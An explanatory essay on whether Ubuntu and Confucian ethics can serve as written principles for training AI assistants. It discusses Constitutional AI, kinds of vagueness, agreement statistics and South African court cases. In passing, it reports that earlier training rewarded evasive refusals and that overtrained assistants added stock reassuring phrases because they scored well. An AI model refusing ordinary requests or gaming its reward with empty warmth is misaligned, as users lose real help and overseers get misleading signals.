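# Vagueness and hierarchy objections to training AI assistants on Ubuntu and Confucian principles

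## Ubuntu, Confucian ethics and written training principles

Ubuntu and Confucian ethics both place relationships between people at the centre of morality. Ubuntu is a set of moral ideas from southern Africa. Confucian ethics developed in China about 2,500 years ago and later spread to Korea, Japan and Vietnam. AI assistants are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers now shape much of an assistant's conduct through principles written in ordinary prose, and some writers want those principles to draw on relational traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

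### Ubuntu

*Ubuntu* literally means "humanness" in the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa. The Sotho-Tswana word is *botho* and the Shona word is *hunhu*. Metz (2011), a philosopher who has tried to restate the ethic as a single principle, starts from the maxim that most discussions of Ubuntu quote, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or *motho ke motho ka batho babang* in Sotho-Tswana. The usual English translation is "a person is a person through other persons".

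An English speaker who reads that sentence without context will probably take it as a descriptive claim that people need other people to survive and do well, which is true but not very interesting. A stronger descriptive reading is that relationships make up what a person is. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) attributes this view to African communitarian thought and contrasts it with views that begin from individual autonomy.

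Metz thinks that southern African speakers mean the maxim primarily as a prescription. In their usage, "person" is a term of value that admits of degrees, so one can be more or less of a person, and more is better. Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop, explained that to praise someone highly is to say that he or she has ubuntu. People may say of someone who lives without regard for others that "he is not a person". Metz compares this to Augustine's remark that an unjust law is no law, by which Augustine meant that the law fell short of what a law should be, not that it didn't exist. So the first half of the maxim is a call to become a person in the full sense, and "through other persons" means doing so through communal relationships. The philosopher Augustine Shutte, whom Metz quotes, described the goal as personal fulfilment of a kind that a selfish person cannot reach.

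The difference between the two kinds of reading matters for AI training. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he should stop speaking to his brother. "People depend on one another" is compatible with any advice. "Become more fully a person through community with others" favors some advice over other advice, though critics and defenders of Ubuntu disagree about how strongly.

There is also no single original Ubuntu. Metz points out that the peoples of pre-colonial southern Africa had different languages, cultures and values, so anyone who appeals to Ubuntu now has to choose an interpretation. He thinks an interpretation is legitimate as long as it is continuous with older beliefs and practices, much as South African lawyers still speak of "Roman Dutch law" without reproducing all of it. A modern restatement that keeps some of a tradition's values and revises others is a *reconstruction*,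 and most of what philosophers now write about Ubuntu is reconstruction.

### Confucian ethics

Confucianism is an inexact translation of the Chinese *Ru*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gender in Confucian Philosophy* (2023) treats it as a family of thought with a long and varied body of texts, rather than the study of one thinker. Three terms recur throughout. *Ren* is humaneness, a care for others that starts in the family and extends outward. When a disciple asked Confucius about *ren*, he answered that it was to love people. *Li* is ritual propriety, which covers ceremonies such as weddings and funerals and everyday manners such as who greets whom and how. *Yi* is rightness, or doing what fits the situation and one's place in it, especially when acting otherwise would be profitable.

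Small gestures can have a lot of moral meaning in this scheme. In the marriage rite of the *Book of Rites*, one of the Confucian classics, the groom does a servant's job by handing the bride the strap she uses to climb into the carriage. This expresses the reverence a husband owes his wife. The man then goes through the gate first and the woman follows, which the text describes as the beginning of the right relation between husband and wife.

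Confucian writers identify five central relationships. The *Mencius*, which records the teaching of a fourth-century BCE philosopher, says what ought to hold in each: affection between father and son, rightness between ruler and minister, distinction between husband and wife, precedence between older and younger, and trust between friends. Friendship is the only one in which neither party ordinarily ranks above the other. A *role duty* is a duty someone has because of their position in such a relationship. Xunzi, a philosopher of the third century BCE, held that drawing such distinctions is what makes people human. He observed that birds and beasts have fathers and sons but lack the affection between father and son.

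The two traditions give someone drafting principles rather different material. Ubuntu's maxim applies to any person in relation to any others, but it doesn't specify what they owe each other. The Confucian list starts from people's positions relative to one another, so it gives more guidance on particular cases, but it also ranks people.

The principles also depend on which Confucianism a drafter has in mind. The classical texts go back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), Mencius and Xunzi, who taught before China had an emperor. Under the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE), the state backed Confucian learning, and texts attributed to Dong Zhongshu tied human roles to a cosmology of yin and yang. The doctrine of the three bonds, in which ruler, father and husband lead minister, son and wife, belongs to this period. Zhu Xi, the most influential Confucian of the Song dynasty (960–1279), taught that one pattern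 or principle runs through all things and that people come to grasp it through study and self-cultivation. This principle is also spelled *li* in English, but it is a different word from the *li* of ritual. Zhu Xi's commentaries later dominated the Chinese civil-service examinations for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars find relations between the sexes more egalitarian in the pre-Han texts than in the Han ones, so two drafters could both write "Confucian" principles in good faith and disagree about the role of wives.

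### How developers train an assistant on written principles

The best-documented method is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed at Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, and described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A *constitution* here is the set of written sentences, called *training principles*, that guides the training. The method was meant to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label thousands of harmful answers.

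Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for each of the two stages of training. They say they chose them in an ad hoc way for research, and that a wider set of stakeholders should redo the work. In a later experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 adults in the United States submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes, according to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). The organisers took the statements that won enough agreement across opinion groups and rewrote each in the form "Choose the response that is more X", because the training process needs a principle that can separate one answer from another. Any maxim from Ubuntu or the *Analects* would need the same conversion.

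The first stage of training is critique and revision. The developers start with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will therefore help with nearly anything. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The developers then ask the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. When asked to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the plan. The cycle repeats with a principle drawn at random each time. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, then trained a new model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision almost always removed most of what was harmful.

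The second stage is preference judgment. The model from the first stage writes two answers to the same prompt, and another model, the *AI judge*, receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One of the principles favours the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The developers do not simply record which letter the judge picks. They read off the probability that the judge assigns to each letter and use

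label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)),

so that a judge that gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) a probability of 0.2 yields a label of 0.75. A judge that can find no difference between the answers under the principle yields something near 0.5, and from such a label the next model learns next to nothing about which answer is better. Again the developers draw a principle at random for each comparison, and Bai and colleagues found that mixing all 16 gave more robust results than relying on one.

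These judgments, called *AI feedback*, are used to train a *preference model* that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant by trial and error to make high-scoring answers more likely. In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting assistant was less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harmlessness.

The finished assistant has been trained on a very large number of verdicts, and it need not have any principle in front of it when it answers a user. A tradition therefore shapes its conduct through whatever the judge's verdicts under that tradition's principles have in common. Bai and colleagues report that when they trained for too long, the assistant began to add stock phrases to most of its replies to hostile prompts, assuring the user of being "valid, valued, and cared for". It produced these warm words because they had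 scored well. Training on principles about care or harmony can go wrong in the same way.

Before Constitutional AI, human raters did the same job as the AI judge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes how contractors compared two responses from a model and selected the better one according to some principle, such as which was more helpful or more harmless. Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons for helpfulness, 135,296 in all, and used the AI judge only for harmlessness. They also had people compare the finished assistants.

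Raters are sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In earlier work, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded assistants for evasive replies, since "I can't answer that" harms nobody. For the 2022 comparisons, workers were told that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The measured gap in harmlessness between the assistant trained only for helpfulness and the one also trained for harmlessness was much smaller than in the earlier work, and Bai and colleagues think the new instruction is part of the reason.

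Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company found that a broad one "worked remarkably well", while longer and more specific ones tended to do worse. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it wants Claude to have, keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Claude uses this document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Ubuntu or Confucian ethics could now be included as several pages of explanation with examples, which suits both traditions better than a single line does. But a judge would still have to use those pages to rank one response above another.

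### Why some writers want relational traditions in the process

Part of the case for training on Ubuntu and Confucian principles is that developers cannot avoid choosing somebody's values. Bai and colleagues concede that some set of principles will govern any general AI system, even if those principles stay hidden. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the one true morality. If that is the standard, a constitution whose sources are nearly all Western needs justification. People from elsewhere would also have to be able to endorse Ubuntu and Confucian principles.

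The data a model learns from may also limit what written principles can change. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people but made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The paper argues that such models favour one point of view and silence other ways of categorising the world. Principles from other traditions might correct for this, but they might also fail to, because the AI judge that applies them has learned what words like "community" and "respect" mean from the same mostly English text. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that it may be hard to give a model a value profile that differs fundamentally from that of its training corpus.

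Anthropic's 2023 list of principles includes four on non-Western perspectives. All four are instructions to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive, whether to a non-Western audience, to people of a non-Western tradition, education or background, or to those from a less industrialised or wealthy society. They treat non-Western people as an audience that might take offence, but do not draw on what any non-Western tradition holds to be right. Advocates of relational ethics want to fill this gap.

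Much AI ethics has taken the principle of respect for autonomy from medical ethics, where it means that each person decides on their own treatment. Amugongo and colleagues think this leaves out the family and community within which people make such decisions. They prefer "respect for persons", a formula from the bioethicist Behrens meant to honour both communal ties and individual choices. They also want developers to build long relationships with the communities their systems affect. Sabelo Mhlambi draws a similar lesson from Ubuntu in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) summarises, arguing that developers should attend to the dignity of everyone affected and accept that seeking consensus will slow them down.

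Most of this is advice to people who build AI, and turning it into something a judge could use to compare two draft answers would take further work. Amugongo and colleagues propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity. They grant that these may overlap with principles found elsewhere, and say the value of their proposal lies in its relational nuances. A relational principle would also need to specify which relationships it covers. Anthropic's 2023 list includes a principle, inspired by DeepMind's rules for its assistant Sparrow, of choosing the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". This need not conflict with relational ethics, since Amugongo and colleagues also criticise designs that encourage emotional attachment to a machine. They care about relationships between people, including those that run through an AI system,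 such as the one between a patient and the developers of a diagnostic tool.

Scholars of Ubuntu and Confucian ethics raise two objections that apply to training principles drawn from these traditions. The vagueness objection, which Metz lists as the most common complaint about Ubuntu, is that its ideas are too imprecise to justify one decision over another. The hierarchy objection is that Confucian role duties rank people by position and subordinate women to men, so an assistant trained on them would learn that ranking too.

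## What it means to call a moral principle too vague

Critics who call a moral principle too vague can mean several different things. A drafter has to know which fault they mean, because rewording the principle fixes only some of them. These faults are easiest to see in ordinary rules about tyres, parks and staff leave.

### Six complaints behind one word

Suppose a traffic rule forbids driving with bald tyres. A new tyre isn't bald and a tyre with no tread left is, but no measurement could settle whether some tyres in between are bald. These are *borderline cases*, and philosophers of language usually reserve the word "vague" for terms that have them. Borderline cases lead to a puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*. If losing one molecule of rubber never makes a sound tyre bald, then no tyre ever goes bald, and nobody can break the rule. In practice,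 legislators avoid the problem by replacing "bald" with a minimum tread depth, which puts nearly every tyre clearly on one side.

*Ambiguity* is a different fault, because each reading of an ambiguous sentence may be precise. If residents of a block of flats are told to put out the recycling biweekly, some will do it twice a week and others every two weeks, and none will doubt what the rule means. He and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the principle "minimize harm". A model may count only physical harm, or may include emotional and reputational harm, and it may switch between the two readings unpredictably. To fix this, the drafter has to pick one reading and write it down.

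A sentence can also be clear but not specific enough. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. She replied that this was too vague, since in some circumstances children were eligible until their 26th birthday. "Over 21" was clear, but it didn't give her the information she needed. Soames concludes that vagueness in this everyday sense depends on the question people are trying to answer. An office rule that staff must tell their manager before taking leave has this fault, which is *generality*. A month's notice and a minute's notice both comply, so the rule doesn't help someone wondering how much notice is decent. Generality is a serious fault in a training principle because two answers may both plainly satisfy the principle and leave the AI judge with a label near 0.5.

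The best-known example in legal philosophy is a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, observes that the rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but that a child's electrically powered toy car is a doubtful case. The people who made the rule had chosen quiet over traffic, but they hadn't considered whether to choose quiet over children's play. Hart calls this *open texture*: however easily a general term applies to familiar cases, new ones can arise in which its application is doubtful. He gives two reasons for this. Lawmakers don't know what will happen, and their aims are unsettled until it does. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because definitions use general words that also need interpreting, and a drafter who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" in advance decides the toy car's case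 without having considered it.

An English court faced a case of this kind in 1951. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces, so the coop counted as a vehicle under the law.

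The American legal scholar Lon Fuller went further than Hart in their 1958 debate. He asked about a working truck from the Second World War that some residents want to mount in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to know whether the rule covers this one. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought a rule had a core of clear applications with uncertainty around it, while Fuller denied that a rule's language could settle any case by itself. Fuller's truck seems to show that readers consult a rule's purpose even when its words look clear. But he had to invent an odd case, and people agree that the rule covers ordinary cars driving through the park. The practical lesson for someone writing training principles is to state the purpose along with the rule, as Anthropic's 2026 constitution tries to do.

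*Incompleteness* appears when there is more than one duty and nobody has ranked them. Suppose a school tells its teachers to keep pupils' confidences and to inform parents of serious worries. Both instructions are clear enough, but a teacher who learns in confidence that a pupil has stopped eating doesn't know which to follow. The chicken coop case also had this problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the courts had to respect Parliament's purposes and also avoid convicting people under a law that didn't unequivocally cover them. Legal systems often supply a ranking, such as the clause in the United States Constitution that puts federal law above state law. In AI training, the instruction to be as helpful as possible to the user frequently conflicts with principles about safety, according to He and colleagues. Developers draw principles at random in Constitutional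 AI, so chance decides which of the two the judge applies.

The last complaint concerns words like "professional". Employers want staff to behave professionally, but colleagues can argue for years about what that involves. The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that some such disputes are both permanent and reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores, judges or end of season, where the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction and another in spin, and each team's supporters call it the true champion. Gallie calls a concept *essentially contested* if it credits people with a valued achievement, people can reasonably rank the parts of that achievement in different orders, and changing circumstances can modify the achievement unpredictably. The rival users must also know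 that others dispute their use and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

Gallie argues that people who disagree about a concept are disputing the same concept, rather than using one word for several things, as long as every side's use of it derives from an exemplar, an earlier model or tradition whose authority they all accept. Interpreters of Ubuntu and Confucian ethics often appeal to shared sources, so *ubuntu* and *ren* look like reasonable candidates for what he calls essentially contested concepts. If they qualify, long disagreement over their meaning does not show that they are empty, but a drafter who turns one of them into a precise principle is taking a side. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, reads Gallie's category as covering concepts that refer to ideals or that people can fully understand only in the light of ideals, which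 would include much of ethics.

### Rules, standards and the uses of vagueness

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit, from *standards*, such as a prohibition on careless driving. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard requires afterward. Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to find out what the right limit is. Standards typically take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicators who judge them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. But rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover. A speed limit catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road and misses a reckless one who stays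 just below it in fog.

Rules therefore tend to look better where the same sort of case keeps recurring, since they are drafted once, while the work of interpreting a vague principle is repeated for every case. This matters less in AI training, despite the huge number of comparisons, because each verdict takes an AI judge little work. The remaining problem is inconsistency between verdicts. Anthropic's success with a broad principle is some evidence that this problem need not be large, though it is one company's experience with one kind of principle.

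Hart's examples help explain when lawmakers should choose a precise rule and when they should choose a vague standard. Legislators can make a rule against killing, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence, because very little outweighs a human life. They cannot do the same for negligence, because nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that would justify an exception. Stopping, looking and listening is good advice at a crossing, unless the driver has a man bleeding to death in the car. So courts use a standard of reasonable care. Soames discusses a British statute of 1933, an example he takes from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, which makes it an offence to neglect or abandon a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Parliament defined a child as someone under sixteen but left "neglect" open, so the offence sets no minimum age for babysitters. That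 is probably wise, since a sensible answer depends on the child, the sitter and the length of the evening.

Moral maxims work mostly as standards, and they do guide people. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, argues that standards guide people's own practical reasoning about what is appropriate in varying circumstances. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016), he adds that value words work best in law where there is good reason to expect the people subject to a norm and the officials enforcing it to apply it in the same way, and worst where there is reason to expect them to apply it differently.

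Legal systems have ways to limit vagueness. Agencies write detailed regulations under broad statutes, courts follow earlier decisions, and American judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. He et al. think that AI training has nothing comparable and that vague principles are therefore riskier there. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, since both work from past patterns and must choose when those patterns could plausibly be extended in several ways. If he is right, a tradition's decided cases and stories may matter as much to an AI model as its maxims.

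### What a training principle needs

A training principle has to meet four requirements. It should apply to many cases, because developers use it on all kinds of conversations. It should separate better responses from worse ones. It should yield *interpretive agreement*, meaning that competent judges who apply it to the same case usually reach the same verdict. If developers attribute it to a tradition, it should also be faithful to that tradition, so that informed adherents would recognise it as something they hold, or at least as a defensible reconstruction of the tradition.

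Meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet another. A principle about the proper order of a wedding procession may separate answers cleanly and faithfully, but hardly any conversation involves one. "Choose the response that is not cruel" applies nearly everywhere, and judges would agree on almost every verdict, but usually because neither answer is cruel. Replacing *ren* with "choose the response that expresses more sympathy" can raise agreement, but it loses most of what Confucians have meant by the word. The six complaints also affect different requirements. Generality mainly harms separation, while ambiguity mainly harms agreement. If a concept is essentially contested, raising agreement is likely to reduce fidelity, at least to the readings that the drafter leaves out.

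### Measuring agreement

He and colleagues measure disagreement among AI judges by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. If p is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Suppose ten judges decide whether a response complies with a principle. If they split 5 to 5, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the most possible with two verdicts. If they split 9 to 1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Unanimity gives 0. Averaging over many cases gives a score for the principle.

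Low entropy has a weakness as evidence. Judges who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they have understood the principle. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this by comparing their agreement with what two people giving the same proportions of verdicts at random would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

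Consider two pairs of raters, each of whom judges 100 responses and agrees on 80.

| | Each rater says "complies" 50 times | Each rater says "complies" 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "complies" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "violates" | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

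The raters in the right-hand column agree slightly less often than chance would predict. Each found ten violations, but they did not agree on any of them, so the principle gives a developer no guidance on which responses to avoid. Reporting "80% agreement" would hide this.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Two raters who agree on 90 of 100 items get a kappa of 0.8 if each says "complies" for half the items, but only about 0.44 if each says it for 90 of them. If both say it every time, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. A fair test of a principle therefore needs many cases where compliance is in question, and its results should include the raw counts as well as kappa.

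Even an excellent agreement score doesn't show that a principle captures the value it was written to express, or that the principle is right. Raters given the principle "choose the response that addresses the user more formally" would probably agree almost perfectly, but if it was written to express *li*, it would leave out the reverence that manners are supposed to convey. AI judges may also agree only because they learned from similar text. A principle can be faithful to its tradition and still be wrong. "Choose the response that more firmly advises a wife to defer to her husband" is easy to apply and reasonably faithful to the three bonds, but even a kappa of 1 would not be a reason to train an assistant on it.

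## Can Ubuntu decide cases? The objection and the South African courts

Most people who object that Ubuntu is vague stop there. The full version of the objection goes further and concludes that Ubuntu cannot tell anyone what to do:

1. A moral principle can guide action only if it separates right acts from wrong ones in a reasonable range of cases.
2. In most of the cases that people disagree about, they can cite Ubuntu with equal justification for opposite verdicts.
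3. Therefore Ubuntu cannot guide action where people need guidance.

Few defenders of Ubuntu reject premise 1, which allows that no principle settles every case. The dispute is over premise 2, especially the words "with equal justification". Two parents seeking custody will both appeal to the best interests of the child, but the standard still has content, because one of them may be wrong about what is good for the child. To establish premise 2, a critic needs cases in which people agree on the facts, understand Ubuntu equally well, and still find nothing in it that favours one side.

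### Where the objection comes from

Metz illustrates the objection with an influential South African commentator's suggestion that what ubuntu means in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Metz's footnote identifies the commentator as Eusebius McKaiser, writing in *Business Day* in November 2009. In the column, which a blog reposted as *ubuntu depends on what you had for* (2009), one of McKaiser's law lecturers makes the joke about "public morality", and McKaiser only wonders whether the lecturer also had ubuntu in mind. McKaiser himself says that ubuntu is a "terribly opaque notion", unfit to guide action or to serve as a basis for legal decisions.

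McKaiser's evidence is *S v Makwanyane*, the 1995 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty. Metz had found at least eight definitions of ubuntu in the judgments, and McKaiser criticises two of them. One judge held, in McKaiser's paraphrase, that ubuntu requires people to respect another's life at least as much as their own. McKaiser replies that this would make it wrong to kill in self-defence, or to kill someone who is committing genocide and refuses to stop. Another judge held that ubuntu requires the state to always try to rehabilitate offenders. McKaiser thinks the appeal to ubuntu here merely gives rehabilitation a more powerful aura.

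The self-defence example is a poor illustration of vagueness, because a definition that forbids killing in self-defence is clear enough to be judged wrong. If McKaiser is right about the eight definitions, the main fault is ambiguity, which a drafter could fix by choosing one of them. McKaiser more or less accepts this, saying that someone may yet state ubuntu clearly and narrowly, and that philosophers at two South African universities have begun to try. He thinks "Not yet" is the most optimistic answer to whether their work has produced a doctrine of practical use.

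Metz also cites Yvonne Mokgoro, a Constitutional Court judge who relied on ubuntu in her decisions, as writing that people can grasp it only on a "know it when I see it" basis. The source is a 1997 talk that she published as the article *Ubuntu and the Law in South Africa* (Mokgoro 1998). Her own wording is milder, that in one's own experience ubuntu seems to be "one of those things that you recognise when you see it". She did say that a precise definition was unattainable, and that defining an African notion abstractly and in a foreign language goes against the African world-view.

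People can often recognise something they can't define, and this is often harmless. Most people can recognise rudeness in their own language, for example, but few could define it. Guidance depends more on whether different people recognise the same things, and Mokgoro offers no evidence on that. Her remark that ubuntu's social value "will always depend on the approach and the purpose" for which someone relies on it is a bigger problem for defenders. If the purpose comes from the person relying on ubuntu, the critic can say that the purpose decides the case rather than ubuntu.

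Academic lawyers raised the objection before McKaiser did. *Reflections on Judicial Views of Ubuntu* (Himonga, Taylor and Pope, 2013) surveys the case law and answers two of these critics. In 1996, English complained that judges had explained ubuntu both too little and too much. They tied it to individual dignity and also to conformity and collective unity, and she thought the Soviet Union had shown that these could be opposites. This is the fault of incompleteness, because a judge who must honour both values has no ranking to apply when they conflict. In 2002, Kroeze listed eighteen values that ubuntu was supposed to include, from communality and respect to joy, love and fulfilment, and called the concept "bloated". Her complaint is closer to generality, because nearly any decent act expresses at least one of the eighteen.

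Himonga and colleagues reply to English that one concept can contain several values without contradiction, as a single outlook can favour both compassion and sharing. That is true, but it doesn't help a judge in a case where compassion for one person means sharing less with another. They concede part of Kroeze's point, writing that long lists of values may leave ubuntu's content unspecified and that a legal concept needs enough detail for different judges to apply it similarly.

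### What people mean by the word

Ubuntu was an everyday word before it became a public slogan. The Zulu cultural movement Inkatha used it in the 1920s in a campaign to revive respect for traditional values, and theologians and management writers later took it up. Some of this history entered the law. Mokgoro's article cites a book on "African transformation management" for the maxim about persons and its meaning.

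In a 2012 article, the Danish researcher Christian Gade sorted explanations of ubuntu given by South Africans of African descent into two groups. Some people described a moral quality that a person can have. Others described a philosophy, ethic or world-view according to which people are interconnected. These answers are reasonably compatible, since someone who holds the world-view may well admire people who have the quality.

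Gade found a more serious disagreement about who counts as a person. Some of the people whose views he studied included every human being. Others included only black people, only those whom a community had incorporated into personhood, or only those who behaved acceptably. His article does not show how common each view is. The disagreement can change the maxim's verdict in a particular case. Suppose an employer asks whether she owes anything to a foreign labourer who has injured himself on her farm. If all human beings are persons, "a person is a person through other persons" gives her a reason to help him. On the narrower readings, it may give her none.

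The fault here is also ambiguity, and a drafter can remove it by writing "every human being". A drafter who does so takes a side in a disagreement among people who use the word, as Gallie's account of contested concepts would predict. Most drafters would take that side without hesitation, but their reason would be a belief in human equality that they probably already held.

### Ubuntu in the Constitutional Court

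Ubuntu entered South African law through the interim constitution of 1993, whose closing passage on national unity included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". The final constitution of 1996 doesn't mention ubuntu, but judges have kept using it. Their decisions are a good test of the objection because judges have to reach a verdict and publish their reasons. For each case, it is useful to ask whether the judges would have reached a different result without the concept.

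In *Makwanyane*, its first case, the Constitutional Court had to decide whether the death penalty was compatible with the interim constitution, and several judges wrote about ubuntu. Pius Langa said that it involves treating another person's life as at least as valuable as one's own, and that everyone is entitled to "unconditional respect" from the community. Tholakele Madala connected it with reforming criminals rather than destroying them. He wrote that society should not take its standards from the murderer, even if the murderer showed no mercy.

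The judges had to choose between readings of ubuntu. A supporter of hanging could have started from the everyday remark that someone without regard for others "is not a person" and argued that a murderer has put himself outside the community. Langa himself wrote that terrible crimes are the antithesis of ubuntu. Mokgoro's article records that when crime was rife, many people lamented the loss of ubuntu and blamed the new Bill of Rights for it. Both people who wanted a gentler state and people who thought the constitution had made the state too permissive could therefore appeal to ubuntu. The phrase in the interim constitution favoured the gentler reading, because it contrasted ubuntu with victimisation and came directly after similar contrasts with vengeance and retaliation. Ordinary usage alone may not have favoured that reading.

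Ubuntu probably didn't change the result. The interim constitution already protected life and dignity and prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, and the court was unanimous, so judges who relied on ubuntu and judges who said little about it reached the same result. When the court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, described a society with ubuntu, he quoted an American judge, William Brennan, on preventing crime instead of killing criminals to get even. Kroeze thought that if ubuntu means what Brennan said, the court didn't need it, and if it means something else, quoting Brennan doesn't explain it.

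In *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), the municipality wanted to evict people living unlawfully on private land. The court had to weigh their housing rights against the landowner's property rights, under a statute that allows an eviction only if it is just and equitable. Albie Sachs, writing for a unanimous court, said that the spirit of ubuntu "suffuses the whole constitutional order" and combines individual rights with a communitarian philosophy. He concluded that judges should hesitate to order an eviction unless the parties had taken all reasonable steps to settle the dispute through mediation. The court refused the eviction.

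Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers (2004) is the best evidence that ubuntu can produce usable guidance. A municipal official could work out from the judgment that they should treat the occupiers as people with views of their own and try to settle the matter with them before going to court. But Sachs derived this from the constitution and the statute as well as from ubuntu, and a sympathetic judge could have reached the same conclusion from the words "just and equitable". The guidance is also about procedure, so if mediation fails, neither ubuntu nor the judgment determines who should have the land.

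A High Court judge soon relied more heavily on ubuntu. In *City of Johannesburg v Rand Properties*, the city wanted to clear dangerous buildings in the inner city and had no plan to rehouse the occupants, most of whom were extremely poor. Judge Jajbhay held that moving them to an informal settlement would contradict the maxim that a person is a person through other persons, and that the city had to give them access to housing in the inner city, near their work. Ubuntu appears to have settled a question here that property law and the housing statutes did not, but that part of the ruling failed on appeal. The higher courts accepted that the city had duties to people in desperate need, but they would not order it to provide inner-city housing that it didn't have.

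*Dikoko v Mokhatla* (2006) was a defamation case against a municipal councillor. The judges of the Constitutional Court agreed that his official position did not protect him but divided over the damages. Mokgoro would have reduced the award, arguing that compensation should restore a respectful relationship between the two men and not simply "enlarge the hole in the defendant's pocket". Sachs would have replaced it with an order to apologise, arguing that dignity and reputation are not commodities. A majority left the award as it was.

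In this case ubuntu changed how some judges would have decided, but not the result. Mokgoro and Sachs both wanted to repair the relationship and thought the award too focused on money, so ubuntu gave them a common direction. It did not settle whether the right remedy was less money or an apology. Both also pointed to the *amende honorable*, an old Roman-Dutch remedy in which the offender retracts the insult and apologises. A judge could have used it without mentioning ubuntu.

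Judges have been more cautious about ubuntu in contract cases, where people rely on knowing in advance what they have agreed to. In *Barkhuizen v Napier* (2007), an insurance policy gave the customer a limited time to sue after the insurer rejected his claim. The Constitutional Court said that public policy decides whether such a clause is enforceable and that ubuntu informs public policy, then allowed the insurer to rely on the clause. In *Everfresh v Shoprite Checkers* (2011), a tenant whose lease contained an option to renew argued that the landlord had to negotiate the renewal in good faith. The majority thought that good faith, respect for serious agreements and ubuntu "may tilt the argument in its favour", but refused to hear the appeal because the tenant had not properly raised the argument in the lower courts. The minority would have gone further, and thought that backing out, for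 commercial reasons, of a promise to negotiate "certainly implicates ubuntu".

The court returned to the issue in *Beadica v Trustees of the Oregon Trust* (2020). Several small businesses funded under a black economic empowerment scheme held leases that they could renew by giving notice six months before the leases ended. They gave notice too late, and the landlord told them to leave. The majority held that values such as fairness, reasonableness and good faith help shape the rules of contract law, but that a judge cannot refuse to enforce a term simply because enforcing it seems unfair. The tenants had not explained why they were late, and they lost. Acting Justice Victor dissented and relied heavily on ubuntu.

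The majority in *Beadica* comes close to accepting the vagueness objection as a legal rule. In its view, abstract values may influence the rules but shouldn't decide individual cases on their own, because nobody could predict the results. The majority placed the same limit on fairness and good faith, which have long histories in European law, so it did not single out an African concept.

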